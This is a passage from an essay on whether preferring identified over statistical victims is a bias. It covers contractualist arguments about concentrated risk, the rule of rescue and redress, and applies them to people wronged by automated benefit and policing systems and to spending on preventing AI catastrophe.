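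Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system on two subjects other than AI risk. The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding, and participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject and another used the system to write about something unrelated.

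The personal stories made both risks feel closer, by almost the same amount. Compared with the expert's story, the gain was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the gains were 0.80 and 0.90.

Support for policy changed much less consistently. On science funding, attitudes moved by only 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, and by 0.10 compared with unrelated writing, which is small enough to be chance. On satellites, they moved by 0.54 and 0.67. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They had also replaced two attitude questions with seven that were more sensitive, which may explain part of the difference. The experiments suggest that people can come to feel closer to a risk without wanting the government to do much more about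 it.

In the science funding experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. Participants felt closer to the subject after imagining their own delayed appointment than after reading about this identified child. The comparison is between oneself and a stranger, so it does not show whether the child's story would have worked better than statistics. The experiments also do not show how people would respond to a story about an AI catastrophe, which has no familiar counterpart like a long wait for a doctor.

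### From a preference to a bias

To show that a preference for identified victims is a bias, a critic must establish that people treat victims in equal need differently and that whatever they are responding to doesn't matter morally. Experiments can establish only the first claim.

Kogut and Ritov call the effect an apparent departure from economic rationality, because money spent this way is unlikely to do the most good. The effect is a mistake only if donors ought to do the most good they can, a moral claim that some critics defend but no donation experiment could prove. Small and colleagues argue more cautiously that nobody can say what the correct gift would be, and that the bias "is simply that people care inconsistently".

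The Pittsburgh pedestrians are a fairly clear case of inconsistency. In every version of the scenario, two people die at the same corner each year, but how much priority participants gave to saving them depended on which total the scenario mentioned. It is hard to think of a moral theory on which the total should matter.

Another of Erlandsson's experiments is harder to judge. One project could treat all six patients who had a disease, and another could treat six patients out of 100. Treatment raised a patient's chance of survival from 20% to 80%. Either project would therefore save the same number of lives on average:

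6 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 3.6.

When people read about only one of the projects, they rated the first 79 out of 100 and the second 44. Someone who counts only expected deaths would call this gap a bias. On the ex ante view, it reflects a real moral difference, because each of the six patients in the first project has a much stronger claim than any of the 100 in the second. The first project raises each patient's chance of survival by 60 percentage points. The second raises it by 6% of that, or 3.6 points, if doctors choose the six at random. The ratings cannot show which interpretation is correct.

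Erlandsson then changed the projects so that the first treated fewer patients than the second. The first treated four patients, all of those in need, and the second treated six of 100. Participants who read about only one project still rated the first far higher, 73 against 44. When other participants had to choose between the two, 33 chose the first and 38 chose the second. Judgements that depend this much on the format of the question are a poor guide to what people value on reflection. However, even an overwhelming vote for either project would only show what people prefer, not whether a concentrated risk gives someone a stronger claim.

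All these experiments also tested only generosity, because the people deciding whether to help had not caused the hunger, the illness or the lost tokens. In the best-documented AI harms, institutions such as Detroit's police and the Australian government caused the harm themselves, so the question is what redress they owe their victims.

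## What could justify favouring the named person?

Philosophers have offered several reasons for favouring identified victims, and two invented cases can help test them. Dana lost her housing benefit because an automated system wrongly classed her as ineligible, and her landlord will evict her next month. Paul lost his benefit to the same error three years ago. The agency has since apologised, repaid him and compensated him for all his other losses from the error. A newspaper has printed both their names and photographs.

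### A name and a face

If publicity gave people a stronger claim, Paul's claim would be as strong as Dana's. But Paul no longer needs help, so donors who sent him money because they had seen his picture would be making a mistake.

Names may not explain whom people help. Heinzerling (2000), a law professor, recalls in *The Rights of Statistical People* that rescue workers crossed the world after the 1999 earthquake in Turkey to dig out survivors whom they knew only by their cries. When somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow them, and this arguably increased the public's alarm. Yet people in big cities regularly give little or nothing to homeless people who look cold and sick and ask them for help. She infers that people respond to knowing that someone is in grave danger, and to how easily they can identify with that person. Her examples are anecdotes,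 but they fit the large experiments that found almost no effect of identifying a victim.

How easily others identify with someone is a poor reason to favour them. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, observes that a nice-looking mother of two attracts more sympathy than a plain, unemployed patient with few friends, though both may need the same treatment. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* cites McKie and Richardson, who ask why people "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention" should have a special claim on resources. Robodebt victims whose names appear only in government files may have lost as much as those who spoke to reporters.

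Knowing who someone is can still be a sign of something that matters. Rescuers often learn who a person is because that person is in extreme danger. Neighbours know the names of people in their own community, and an agency has a file on everyone it has wronged.

### Concentrated risk

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends helping the person in extreme danger, even when the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. His argument builds on the contractualism that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, under which an act is right if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and they may not combine their objections. So the late passengers on Curran's driverless train could never outweigh the unconscious man in front of it.

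In that case it is clear who will suffer. Frick extends the theory to risk with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless the authorities produce a vaccine. They can choose only one, as Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains:

| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg | 0 |
| 2 | Gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death | 1,000 |
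| 3 | Fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 whom doctors have already identified | 1,000 |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. To see why, take one child, Ann, and ask what a guardian who cared only about her would choose. Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8. The expected value of vaccine 2 for her is

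0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

The guardian would choose vaccine 2, and so would the guardian of every other child, because the calculation is the same for all of them. An official who chooses vaccine 2 can tell every family, including those whose child dies, that it was the best choice for their child at the time. An official who chooses vaccine 3 cannot say this to the parents of the 1,000 identified children, because those children were certain from the start to die under it. Each of them has a much stronger objection to vaccine 3 than anyone has to a paralysed leg.

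On the ex post view, vaccines 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart. Either way, some child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger objection than any child who would lose the use of a leg. An ex post contractualist therefore seems forced to choose vaccine 1, which would disable a million children. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this the wrong conclusion, since it is acceptable to immunise children against serious non-fatal diseases even when the vaccine will kill a few of them.

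Frick uses the same theory to defend rescues, with a miners' case much like the one Stefánsson describes. A miner, Jones, will die without an expensive rescue, and the money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 colleagues from 3% to 1%. The safety work would prevent two expected deaths (100 × 0.02), while the rescue would prevent one. But if there were only one colleague, Bob, everyone would agree that saving Jones from certain death matters more than cutting Bob's risk by two percentage points. Each of the other 99 has the same claim as Bob. On this theory claims do not add up, so nobody's claim is stronger than Jones's, and the company should rescue him.

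Frick has also written a chapter on whether money to fight HIV should go to treatment or prevention. A patient who will die without drugs is in Jones's position, while a prevention campaign slightly lowers the risk for each of many uninfected people.

Rüger points out that this argument justifies favouring an identified person only when, and because, that person's claim is stronger than any competing one. The argument does not depend on Jones's name, so an unidentified person in equal danger should get the same priority, but it is unclear whether Frick's theory allows this.

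Rüger tests the theory with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. The villain will either shoot at the ordinary box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack and leave the people inside slightly disfigured for life. Somebody has to choose which group he shoots at, and if nobody does, he will kill everyone. If the chooser can see a woman called Zeta in the ordinary box, a contractualist will save her, because none of the other hostages stands to lose nearly as much.

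Suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the ordinary one. Full health is again worth 10, and disfigurement lowers it to 9.5. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage's expected value is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Given what anyone knows, shooting at the ordinary box is better for every hostage, so on Frick's theory the chooser should let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change what is right, and this objection seems sound.

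An ex ante contractualist can avoid this result by adopting Steuwer's version of the view. It is already settled who is in the ordinary box, so that person has a full claim, just like the Californian whose genes make the dust cloud deadly. But Frick treats ignorance and real chance alike, so he cannot give this answer without changing his theory.

The disagreement matters less for automated decisions than for glass boxes, because officials can often find out who is at risk. Frick considers a vaccine that will fail for certain children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He thinks giving it would be justifiable because there are limits to what anyone must spend to find out whether each child is at risk. A government would not have that excuse if it could cheaply run its formula on old records before sending out debt notices, as Australia's could have done.

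The ex ante view also has trouble with rules that look good to everyone beforehand but then treat a few people terribly. Suikkanen describes a rule that would pick a tiny minority at random and force them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. Each person would probably benefit from the research and would probably not be picked, so nobody seems to have a reason to object in advance. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of such rules, though he later accepted it.

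A defender of the ex ante view can answer by splitting a policy into stages and asking, before each one, whether it can be justified to every person given what people know by then. The experiments fail this test. After the draw, doctors would have to force a particular person to take part, and that person's good odds before the draw would no longer justify this to them. Vaccine 2 passes because, after the injections, nobody has to do anything to a child they know to be unlucky.

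An automated benefit system could pass at the first stage and fail later. If it decides claims quickly and rarely makes mistakes, every claimant may have better prospects with it before any claims are decided. But once Dana has shown the agency that she is eligible, the agency has to justify to her keeping the benefit stopped even though she will lose her home as a result. It cannot do this by pointing to the gains for other claimants.

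Dana's risk is concentrated, so this reason applies to her. Suppose the money needed to keep her housed could instead cut the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 5,000 people. On the ex ante view, none of them has a claim nearly as strong as hers. But someone with a one-in-three chance of dying probably has a stronger claim than Dana, even if nobody knows that person's name, because death is so much worse than eviction. The reason doesn't apply to Paul, whose risk of another wrong decision is about the same as any other claimant's.

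### How many statistical lives is Jones worth?

If different people's claims are never added together, the company should rescue Jones however many colleagues the safety work would protect. With 1,000 colleagues, it would give up 20 expected lives to save him. Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" here and says that other moral reasons, such as the much greater loss of life, must at some point prevail. Critics of favouring identified victims raise the same objection using cases in which hundreds would die.

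Rüger replies that a theory is not worth much if its defenders bring in other principles whenever it gives a bad answer. An ex post contractualist could do the same and choose vaccine 2 because disabling a million children would be so bad overall. Rüger also doubts that the ex post view requires leaving Jones to die in the original case. The safety work would prevent two deaths in expectation, but the chance that it would prevent at least two is about 60%, so it might well save one person or nobody.

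John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a similar limit. Many people think we should save the greater number, and also that we should save those most at risk. John argues that ex ante contractualism matches people's intuitions in many cases where these principles conflict, but that it may be impossible to make it match all of them.

Stefánsson defends a more moderate priority for identified people, based on the idea that each extra percentage point of survival chance has less moral value than the one before. On this view, raising one person's chance of survival from zero to 2% matters more than raising someone else's from 97% to 99%.

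Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Rescuing Jones raises his chance from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Safety work raises each colleague's chance from 0.97 to 0.99, a gain of about 0.0101. The safety work must then protect 99 colleagues to match rescuing Jones, compared with 50 if we count only expected deaths. Saving Jones therefore counts as much as saving about two statistical lives. With 100 colleagues the choice is almost a tie, and with 1,000 the company should clearly pay for the safety work.

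A different curve would give Jones a larger or smaller priority, and no experiment can show which curve is morally correct. But someone who accepts the idea can favour identified victims while still taking into account how many people are affected, and a defender of Dana's claim could do the same.

### The rule of rescue

The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the feeling that we must save people who are about to die, whatever it costs. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes his line "We throw a rope to the drowning", but Jonsen worried that the imperative was becoming "more instinctive than rational". Oregon's health planners encountered this imperative when they ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness alone. They had to reorder much of the list because officials and the public wanted to prioritise potentially life-saving treatments such as appendectomies.

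Verweij defines the rule of rescue as the claim that saving people in need here and now can justify great expense, even when prevention would save more lives. For example, some patients with rare inherited diseases need enzyme treatment that can cost 350,000 euros a year. Verweij thinks contractualism fails to defend the rule, although it looks like a natural defence because it puts individuals before totals.

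On the ex ante view, the patient's claim is stronger than that of any healthy person whom prevention would make slightly safer. On the ex post view, the people who will die without prevention have claims as strong as the patient's, and there are more of them. So this defence of favouring the patient works only if contractualists can justify ignoring the ex post view. They usually argue that the ex post view would forbid ordinary activities such as flying, because aircraft occasionally kill people on the ground. Verweij replies that forbidding flying seems absurd only because so many travellers would each lose something, and contractualists are not allowed to add up those losses.

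Even the ex ante view has odd results when officials set budgets in advance. Suppose a health service decides in January how to spend its money for the year. Patients who are already ill have strong claims to an expensive drug, but people who will fall ill in March are still only at risk. If the service funds the drug only for the January patients, the March patients will go without, although they have the same illness. Verweij calls this highly arbitrary, if not unfair. The service could reopen the budget whenever someone falls ill, but then some patient would always have a stronger claim than anyone who would benefit from prevention, and the service might never pay for prevention.

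Verweij therefore bases the rule on the community. In some kinds of solidarity, people share risks because each expects to benefit, as in an insurance scheme or when a miner supports rescues because he may need one himself. In what Verweij calls constitutive solidarity, people share others' burdens because doing so is part of what makes them a community. The Chilean rescue meant that the trapped men and their families were not on their own. A mining town can survive a miner's death after a failed rescue, but Verweij thinks it would fall apart if it abandoned him and spent the money on cheaper ways of saving lives.

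Unlike concentrated risk, the argument explains why people keep digging for someone whose chances are already poor. But it has limits, as Verweij acknowledges. Saving lives also matters, so a community may not spend everything on rescues. The argument also applies only where the victim has a real link to the community's identity. Miners in a mining town have one, but patients with a rare disease usually do not, and Verweij rejects the rule of rescue as a basis for healthcare budgets. Rulli and Millum (2016) go further and call the institutional rule indefensible.

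A more serious problem is that solidarity depends on whom people regard as one of their own. Verweij warns that popularity, good looks or an influential family could then decide who gets help. The Americans who offered less for Russian children may not have regarded them as their own. Victims of faulty benefit systems are especially vulnerable to this, because the agency that wronged them may have publicly called them cheats.

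Whether solidarity helps Dana depends on her neighbours. If they see her eviction as a threat to their community, they have a reason to help her that they do not have to help a stranger at equal risk in another city. If they think she was cheating, this argument does not support favouring her, although her need is the same. Paul may have benefited from solidarity during his dispute, but there is no longer any danger for his neighbours to share.

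Solidarity does not always favour the identified victim either. Verweij notes that a trapped miner's plight threatens his community only symbolically, whereas a war or natural disaster threatens it directly. An AI catastrophe would also be a direct threat. People feel solidarity more readily when the danger is immediate and they know the victims, but that feeling does not show that a distant threat to the whole community matters less.

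### Redress

The arguments from concentrated risk and solidarity would apply equally if Dana had lost her income through illness. But the agency caused her loss, which gives her a further claim against it. A thief who stole a thousand dollars from her could not refuse to return it because a hospital would put the money to better use. An agency that wrongly stopped her benefit cannot use this excuse either. Similarly, Verweij allows that society's responsibility for a patient's illness may be a reason to pay for treatment that is not cost-effective.

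Victims are owed redress even if nobody knows their names. Someone whose benefit stopped because of the same error has the same claim as Dana, even if nobody has reviewed their file. The agency can pay only the people it finds, so it also has a duty to look for them. For the same reason, the audit of old face recognition cases that Detroit agreed to is part of what the city owes, along with the money it paid Robert Williams.

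Heinzerling argues that people also have rights before they are harmed. Nobody thinks that a man may shoot someone because the death is worth 10 million dollars to him and a life is officially worth less. Yet regulators weigh the cost of making an industry safer against the value of a statistical life. When Heinzerling wrote, that value was 5.8 million dollars at the Environmental Protection Agency and 2.5 million at the Department of Transportation. If preventing a death costs more, the regulator may let it happen, even though other people's actions cause it and the victim has done nothing wrong.

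Courts also put a price on life when they award damages for a wrongful death, but by then the person is dead, and the only alternative is to give the family nothing. Heinzerling thinks courts can do this without treating lives as things with a price, whereas a regulator who sets the price in advance is deciding whose death to permit. Analysts defend the practice by saying they price only "statistical" lives. She replies that a statistical life belongs to a real person who will die, and that almost anyone in danger can be described as a statistical or an identified life.

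Anyone who cites Heinzerling to justify favouring identified victims has to accept that statistical people have the same right not to be harmed. They include people whom police will wrongly arrest next year and people whom a reckless AI developer is putting at risk.

A right against all risk would be unworkable, however, since driving endangers strangers. Contractualists have recently debated what we owe people harmed by a risky activity that we permit. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on his field. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will be injured.

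Suppose that 500,000 dollars would fully make up for the injury. One scheme pays this sum to each person who is hit. Another pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and gives the injured nothing more. Each person's expected payment is the same:

500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.50 dollars.

An ex ante contractualist who considers only people's prospects has no reason to prefer the first scheme, and would have to prefer the second if the advance payment rose to a dollar. Endörfer calls it callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that the 50 cents he was paid had already compensated him.

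The philosopher Yunmeng Cai argues that a guarantee of compensation would spare everyone at risk some fear. Endörfer answers that a one-in-a-million risk frightens few people and that a slightly larger advance payment would make up for the fear. People who dislike gambling might still prefer the guarantee, because it works like insurance. But he argues that if the risk is small, a large enough advance payment would persuade them to accept it instead.

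An ex ante contractualist could also split the policy into stages. After the accident Jeb's loss is certain, and a tiny sum from each passenger would repair much of it, so the passengers should pay. This amounts to a generous duty to help people in need. Endörfer argues that if the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the whole 500,000 dollars, the ex post view would also permit flying, because nobody would be left with a serious uncompensated injury. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, which is that it permits useful but risky activities. Splitting the policy would still get Jeb his money, though, which may satisfy someone who cares more about him than about which theory is right.

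Jeb's case matters for AI because lawful and careful systems will still make some errors. Police might follow every rule on face recognition and still arrest an innocent person. On Endörfer's account the public should compensate that person even if no officer did anything wrong, because everyone else benefits from the searches. Dana's case is easier, since the agency made a mistake about her and is refusing to correct it. The agency owes her the benefit, the arrears and whatever it takes to stop the eviction.

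Paul has already received full compensation, which Endörfer, following Robert Nozick, defines as leaving a person no worse off than if the harm had never happened. Paul can insist that the agency fix its system, but so can every other claimant, and his past suffering does not entitle him to money that could help someone else. Few real victims are fully compensated. The fixed payments in the latest Robodebt settlement, for example, will not make up for a lost home or a breakdown. People who have received some money can therefore still have a strong claim to the rest.

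### Who owes what, and from which budget?

Money for victims like Dana and money for preventing an AI catastrophe usually come from different institutions with different duties. The body that wronged Dana owes her redress. The duty to prevent a catastrophe falls mainly on the companies that build dangerous systems and the governments that can regulate them. Detroit paid Robert Williams 300,000 dollars, and it would not have spent that money on AI safety research if he had lost his case.

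A philanthropist who has wronged nobody doesn't owe Dana redress. She can pay for Dana's lawyer, but as a helper she has to compare Dana with everyone else she could help. Dana still has the claim that comes from concentrated risk, and solidarity may count for something if the philanthropist lives in the same town. So redress, the reason that most clearly favours Dana, applies to the agency and not to most donors who might read about her.

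A national government may have both duties at once. Australia owes money to Robodebt victims and is also responsible for protecting its population from disasters. But it can pay for research on AI risk from any part of its budget, so there is no reason to take the money from people it has wronged. Treating redress as a debt doesn't mean it must come first in every emergency. A government might be right to delay payments for a month to stop an imminent attack, as a debtor might spend borrowed money to save a drowning child. It would still owe the money, plus compensation for the delay.

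One company could also owe both duties, if it sold a faulty benefit system and was building a much more dangerous one. Endörfer notes that those who pay for compensation can object when it costs them too much. On the ex post view, the usual conclusion is then that the activity should stop. So a company that could not afford both to compensate its victims and to make its new system safe would have a reason to stop building that system, and could not use the cost of one duty as an excuse for neglecting the other.

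Prevention is also more urgent when a harm, such as death, is one that Endörfer says no payment can make good. A benefit agency can correct most of its mistakes late, though the delay harms people like Dana. If a developer's system killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

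## Why do critics call the preference a bias?

Preferring identified victims is a bias only if the difference between identified and statistical victims does not matter morally. Those who give more weight to concentrated risks think it does matter, because a person facing certain death has a stronger claim than anyone facing a small risk. Critics answer with cases in which following this argument would mean letting hundreds of people die to save one.

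### One man or 800 strangers

In Francis's example, an official can either save a Californian called Ted from certain death or stop the New York lottery, which will kill 800 of eight million people. Each New Yorker's chance of dying is one in 10,000, so on the ex ante view Ted has by far the strongest claim. The view implies that the official should save Ted and let the 800 die, unless the New Yorkers' weak claims can be added together.

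In a more extreme version, Ted will lose only his left hand, while the lottery will kill a trillion of the quintillion (a million trillion) people who live in the Andromeda galaxy and matter as much as humans do. Each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and most people would accept that risk to avoid losing a hand. By the same reasoning, the official should save the hand and let a trillion people die. Francis thinks a view with this result must be false.

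Nobody has reliable intuitions about a trillion deaths, so the first version matters more. Health ministries deal with numbers of that size every year. The identified person need not be certain to die, either. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar compares a man, Xavier, who has a one-in-two chance of dying, with a crowd whose members each have a one-in-ten-million chance. If the crowd numbers a billion, 100 will die on average. The ex ante view implies that we should still help Xavier, however large the crowd, a conclusion Lazar calls "obviously wrong".

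These cases count against giving identified victims absolute priority, but a limited priority survives them. Suppose again that the moral value of a survival chance is its square root, the curve used earlier to illustrate Stefánsson's view. Saving Ted is then worth 1. Stopping the lottery raises each New Yorker's chance of survival from 0.9999 to 1, which is worth about 0.00005, and for eight million people this comes to

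8,000,000 × 0.00005 = 400.

Ted counts for about twice as much as a statistical victim, and the official should still save the 800.

### Otsuka's sequence

Otsuka (2015) argues in *Risking life and limb* that a claim against death should be weakened only by uncertainty about whether anyone will die, not by uncertainty about who it will be. The New York lottery is certain to kill someone, so the claims against it keep their full strength.

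Otsuka supports this with the dust cloud, the wheel and the guns that threaten forty million Californians. In Steuwer's presentation, the government must stop a comet carrying a deadly germ, and both ways of doing so have a side effect. If the government chooses the first, a Florida man named Bob Johnson will certainly lose a leg. If it chooses the second, the Californians will be exposed to one of the three dangers.

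The dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain gene. As far as anyone knows, each Californian has a one in forty million chance of being that person, which is no worse than the risk of crossing a road. Yet most people think that Johnson should lose his leg. Adding up forty million tiny claims could give this answer, but that method gives terrible results elsewhere. Scanlon describes a worker receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room while millions watch a football match. If tiny claims always add up, with enough viewers we should leave him there until the match ends.

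Otsuka answers that nobody suffers the viewers' combined annoyance, whereas one Californian will suffer the full harm that the forty million small risks add up to. That person is as real as Johnson, even though we don't know who it is.

Rüger makes a similar point with two vaccines. Each will save 999,000 of a million children and fail the other 1,000. Those 1,000 are different children for each vaccine, and nobody can identify them. The doctors have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so they pick one at random. Before the injections, they recover a lost database and learn which 1,000 children their vaccine will fail. On Frick's version of the ex ante view, those children now have strong claims, and the doctors should switch to the other vaccine, whose victims are still unknown. But switching would only replace 1,000 deaths with 1,000 others. In practice, names are useful because doctors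 can look for another treatment for those children. If there is none, it is hard to see why learning the names should make any difference.

In the roulette wheel case, who will die is not determined until the wheel stops, but Otsuka still thinks that Johnson should lose his leg. In the case with the guns, even the number of deaths is uncertain, and Otsuka again concludes that we should prevent the greatest expected harm rather than favour the victim we can identify.

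The order of the cases matters because each differs only a little from the one before. Anyone who wants to spare Johnson's leg has to say which case introduces the moral difference. Frick says it is the dust cloud, if finding the person with the gene would be impossible or too expensive. Steuwer says it is the wheel, because that is the first case in which no particular person faces certain death. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, another contractualist, says it is the guns, because it is no longer certain that anyone will die.

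Reibetanz Moreau's position is the hardest to defend. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Somebody will almost certainly be harmed, but the coin could land on its edge and harm neither of them. As Steuwer points out, such a remote possibility can hardly change what we owe the two people.

### A victim nobody could ever name

If the government sacrifices Johnson's leg to avoid spinning the wheel, no one will ever learn which Californian it saved, because a wheel that was never spun has no result. Steuwer notes that, on most theories of statements about what would have happened, a claim such as "the ball would have hit Charlotte Williams" is neither true nor false.

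Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, considers wrongs that have a particular victim, such as ignoring somebody's SOS. Not giving to charity is often different. Suppose a gift would pay for malaria nets, and chance events in shipping would decide which village got them. If the donor keeps the money, some children in the region will die, but there may be no fact about which of them the nets would have saved. Hare asks whether people who don't give can take consolation in the thought that nobody in particular is worse off.

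Otsuka thinks that the missing fact about who would have died does almost nothing to weaken the case for preventing the greater harm. His view is easier to accept because only people who were spared are impossible to name. If the wheel spins, a particular Californian will be dead, and her family will know why. If the official saves Ted, newspapers will be able to print the names of 800 dead New Yorkers, but if the official stops the lottery, nobody will ever know who would have been on the list. We can't identify the people who benefit when a harm is prevented, but this doesn't show that there is less reason to prevent it.

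Steuwer replies that an action must be justifiable to someone. He imagines the president apologising for choosing the option that threatens California. The president speaks to one person whether he addresses Charlotte Williams by name or as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". But an apology to "the Californian who is going to die", made before the wheel has stopped, addresses nobody yet. If the government protects the Californians instead, Johnson loses his leg and can fairly ask whose objection led to that, a question nobody will ever be able to answer.

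Counting the chance that someone will die also makes the answer depend on who decides. Suppose that polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but would give each person an independent one-in-forty-million chance of dying. If the state decides, there is a 63% chance that somebody will die, so on the ex post view it should probably not use the chemical. A county with 450,000 residents faces only about a 1% chance that any of them will die, so it may go ahead. If every county were that small, each could permissibly use the chemical even though the state could not, and each resident's risk would be the same in both cases.

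Francis, although a critic of the ex ante view, finds a similar fault in Otsuka's argument. Suppose that 99 million people each hold one ticket in a deadly lottery with 100 million tickets, and that stopping it would mean letting 99 million other people break a finger. There is a 99% chance that someone will die. But if Bill were the only person in the lottery, it would be fine to prevent the broken fingers instead, just as it is fine to drive a patient with a broken finger to hospital at a tiny risk to pedestrians. Adding other ticket holders doesn't change Bill's risk, so it shouldn't strengthen his claim. The same is true of every other ticket holder, so none of them has a strong claim.

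It is a mistake to give "someone" a claim that no particular person has. Francis still thinks the official should save the 800, arguing that even small risks of death may be added up and weighed against a certain death. Critics can therefore reject absolute priority for Ted without Otsuka's theory of claims.

### Does the ex ante view add people up as well?

Ex ante contractualists refuse to add up different people's claims, but Rüger argues that their theory does so anyway. In his example, a villain has hostages in opaque glass boxes. The one hostage in ordinary glass will lose 10 points of well-being if the villain shoots at that box, and those in heavier glass will lose 0.5 each if he shoots at theirs.

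The answer on Frick's version of the ex ante view depends on how many hostages are in heavier boxes. If there are *n* of them, shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of losing 10 points. Shooting at the others gives each an *n*/(*n* + 1) chance of losing 0.5. Shooting at the ordinary box is better for everyone, as far as they know, whenever

0.5 × *n* > 10.

So the person in the ordinary box should live if there are 19 people in heavier boxes, but die if there are 21. Someone who openly added up disfigurements until they outweighed a death would change their mind at the same point. Yet the extra hostages do not make anyone's injury worse.

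Frick describes his method as "counting the numbers without aggregating", because extra hostages matter only by lowering each person's chance of being in the ordinary box. That is a fair reply to Rüger's charge when the odds are real, as they are before a wheel spins. But one hostage was in the ordinary box from the start, so the charge succeeds against Frick's theory. It fails against Steuwer's, which counts that hostage's claim in full.

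Frick makes a similar accusation against the ex post view, which seems to merge the objections of different people in different possible futures into one. Rüger replies that if a mine is left unsafe, one miner may suffer the whole harm, whereas nobody suffers all the headaches that a lifetime's supply of aspirin would prevent. In a later thesis, *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (2020), Rüger proposes comparing the strongest complaint that we should expect against each option. This would protect the trillion Andromedans, because death is worse than losing a hand. With Ted and the 800, the strongest complaint on each side is against death, so the proposal gives only a tie, and a further rule that larger numbers break ties has to settle it.

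### Frick's second set of reasons

Frick accepts that absolute priority for identified victims is wrong, as his remarks about 1,000 miners showed. He answers that claims, or what each person can demand, are only one part of morality. They give rise to reasons of equity, which favour Ted. There are also reasons of well-being, which come from how much better or worse off our actions make people, whoever they turn out to be. These favour the 800, and they outweigh the reasons of equity when enough lives are at stake.

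Lazar calls this kind of answer a dead end. If total well-being can outweigh a person's claim, then some number of cured headaches must outweigh a life, and the point of refusing to add up claims was to rule this out. Frick recognises that his reasons of well-being must apply to deaths but not to headaches. Francis replies that a rule with the right limits would already determine when to save statistical lives and when to ignore trivial harms, so Frick would no longer need the reasons of equity.

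This last step is too quick. Frick thinks that a company should rescue one trapped miner even when safety work would prevent two expected deaths, and reasons of well-being alone would not support that. He needs reasons of equity when the numbers are close and reasons of well-being when they are far apart, but he has no rule for weighing one against the other. Without such a rule, an official can't use his theory to decide whether to save Ted when the lottery will kill five people, or fifty.

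A second set of reasons would not help Frick with the glass boxes either. Rüger points out that 25 disfigurements add up to 12.5 points, so reasons of well-being also favour letting the person in the ordinary box die.

### Steuwer's defence

Steuwer defends the ex ante verdict by asking what the people at risk would be allowed to do for themselves. Suppose Johnson will lose his leg unless a Californian calls an ambulance, and the ambulance has a one-in-forty-million chance of skidding and killing the caller. She would be obliged to call it. If she may not put her own tiny risk ahead of Johnson's leg, she can hardly complain when the government doesn't do so for her, even if she turns out to be the one who is killed.

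This is a good argument about one Californian, but a critic can say that it leaves out the other 39,999,999. Steuwer therefore considers a wheel that releases ten balls and kills ten people. Each Californian's risk is now one in four million, still less than a twentieth of an American's lifetime risk of being struck by lightning. He thinks we may still save Johnson's leg, and gives three judgements that many people share:

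- It is better to spare forty million people a two-month limp than to prevent ten random deaths from the vaccine that would spare them.
- It is better to prevent ten random deaths than to save Johnson's leg.
- It is better to save Johnson's leg than to spare forty million people a two-month limp.

These judgements form a cycle, so at least one must be rejected, and Steuwer rejects the one about Johnson and the ten deaths. He adds that describing the choice as "ten deaths or one leg" already assumes the ex post view. One could equally describe it as a choice between one leg and a tiny reduction in risk for each of forty million people.

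Francis answers each point. Views that add up people's claims in some cases but not others lead to circular rankings even when nobody is taking a risk, so the circle is no special reason to abandon statistical victims. Both descriptions of the choice are also accurate, since each person at risk will probably be fine and yet people will die. Francis seems right that mentioning the deaths doesn't beg the question.

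Steuwer also argues that the charge of bias applies to his critics. Suppose that a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing every Californian and will otherwise harm nobody. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the wheel, but now even the worst-off person will very probably be unharmed. An ex post contractualist who discounts claims for the improbability of harm must save Johnson's leg rather than prevent this risk, and so also neglects a statistical life. Otsuka may avoid this result if he counts only expected deaths.

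Steuwer's view does not always favour identified victims. In a case he adapts from Hare, a rescuer can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and flip a coin to decide which of two people to save. Going north deprives each of the two of a one-in-two chance of surviving, and he thinks claims that strong can be added together. The two could also complain that going north shares out chances unequally, so the rescuer should go south. Steuwer also accepts that enough statistical deaths would override an identified victim's claim, just as a moral catastrophe may override someone's rights. This brings him closer to Frick than he first appears, and like Frick he doesn't say where the threshold lies.

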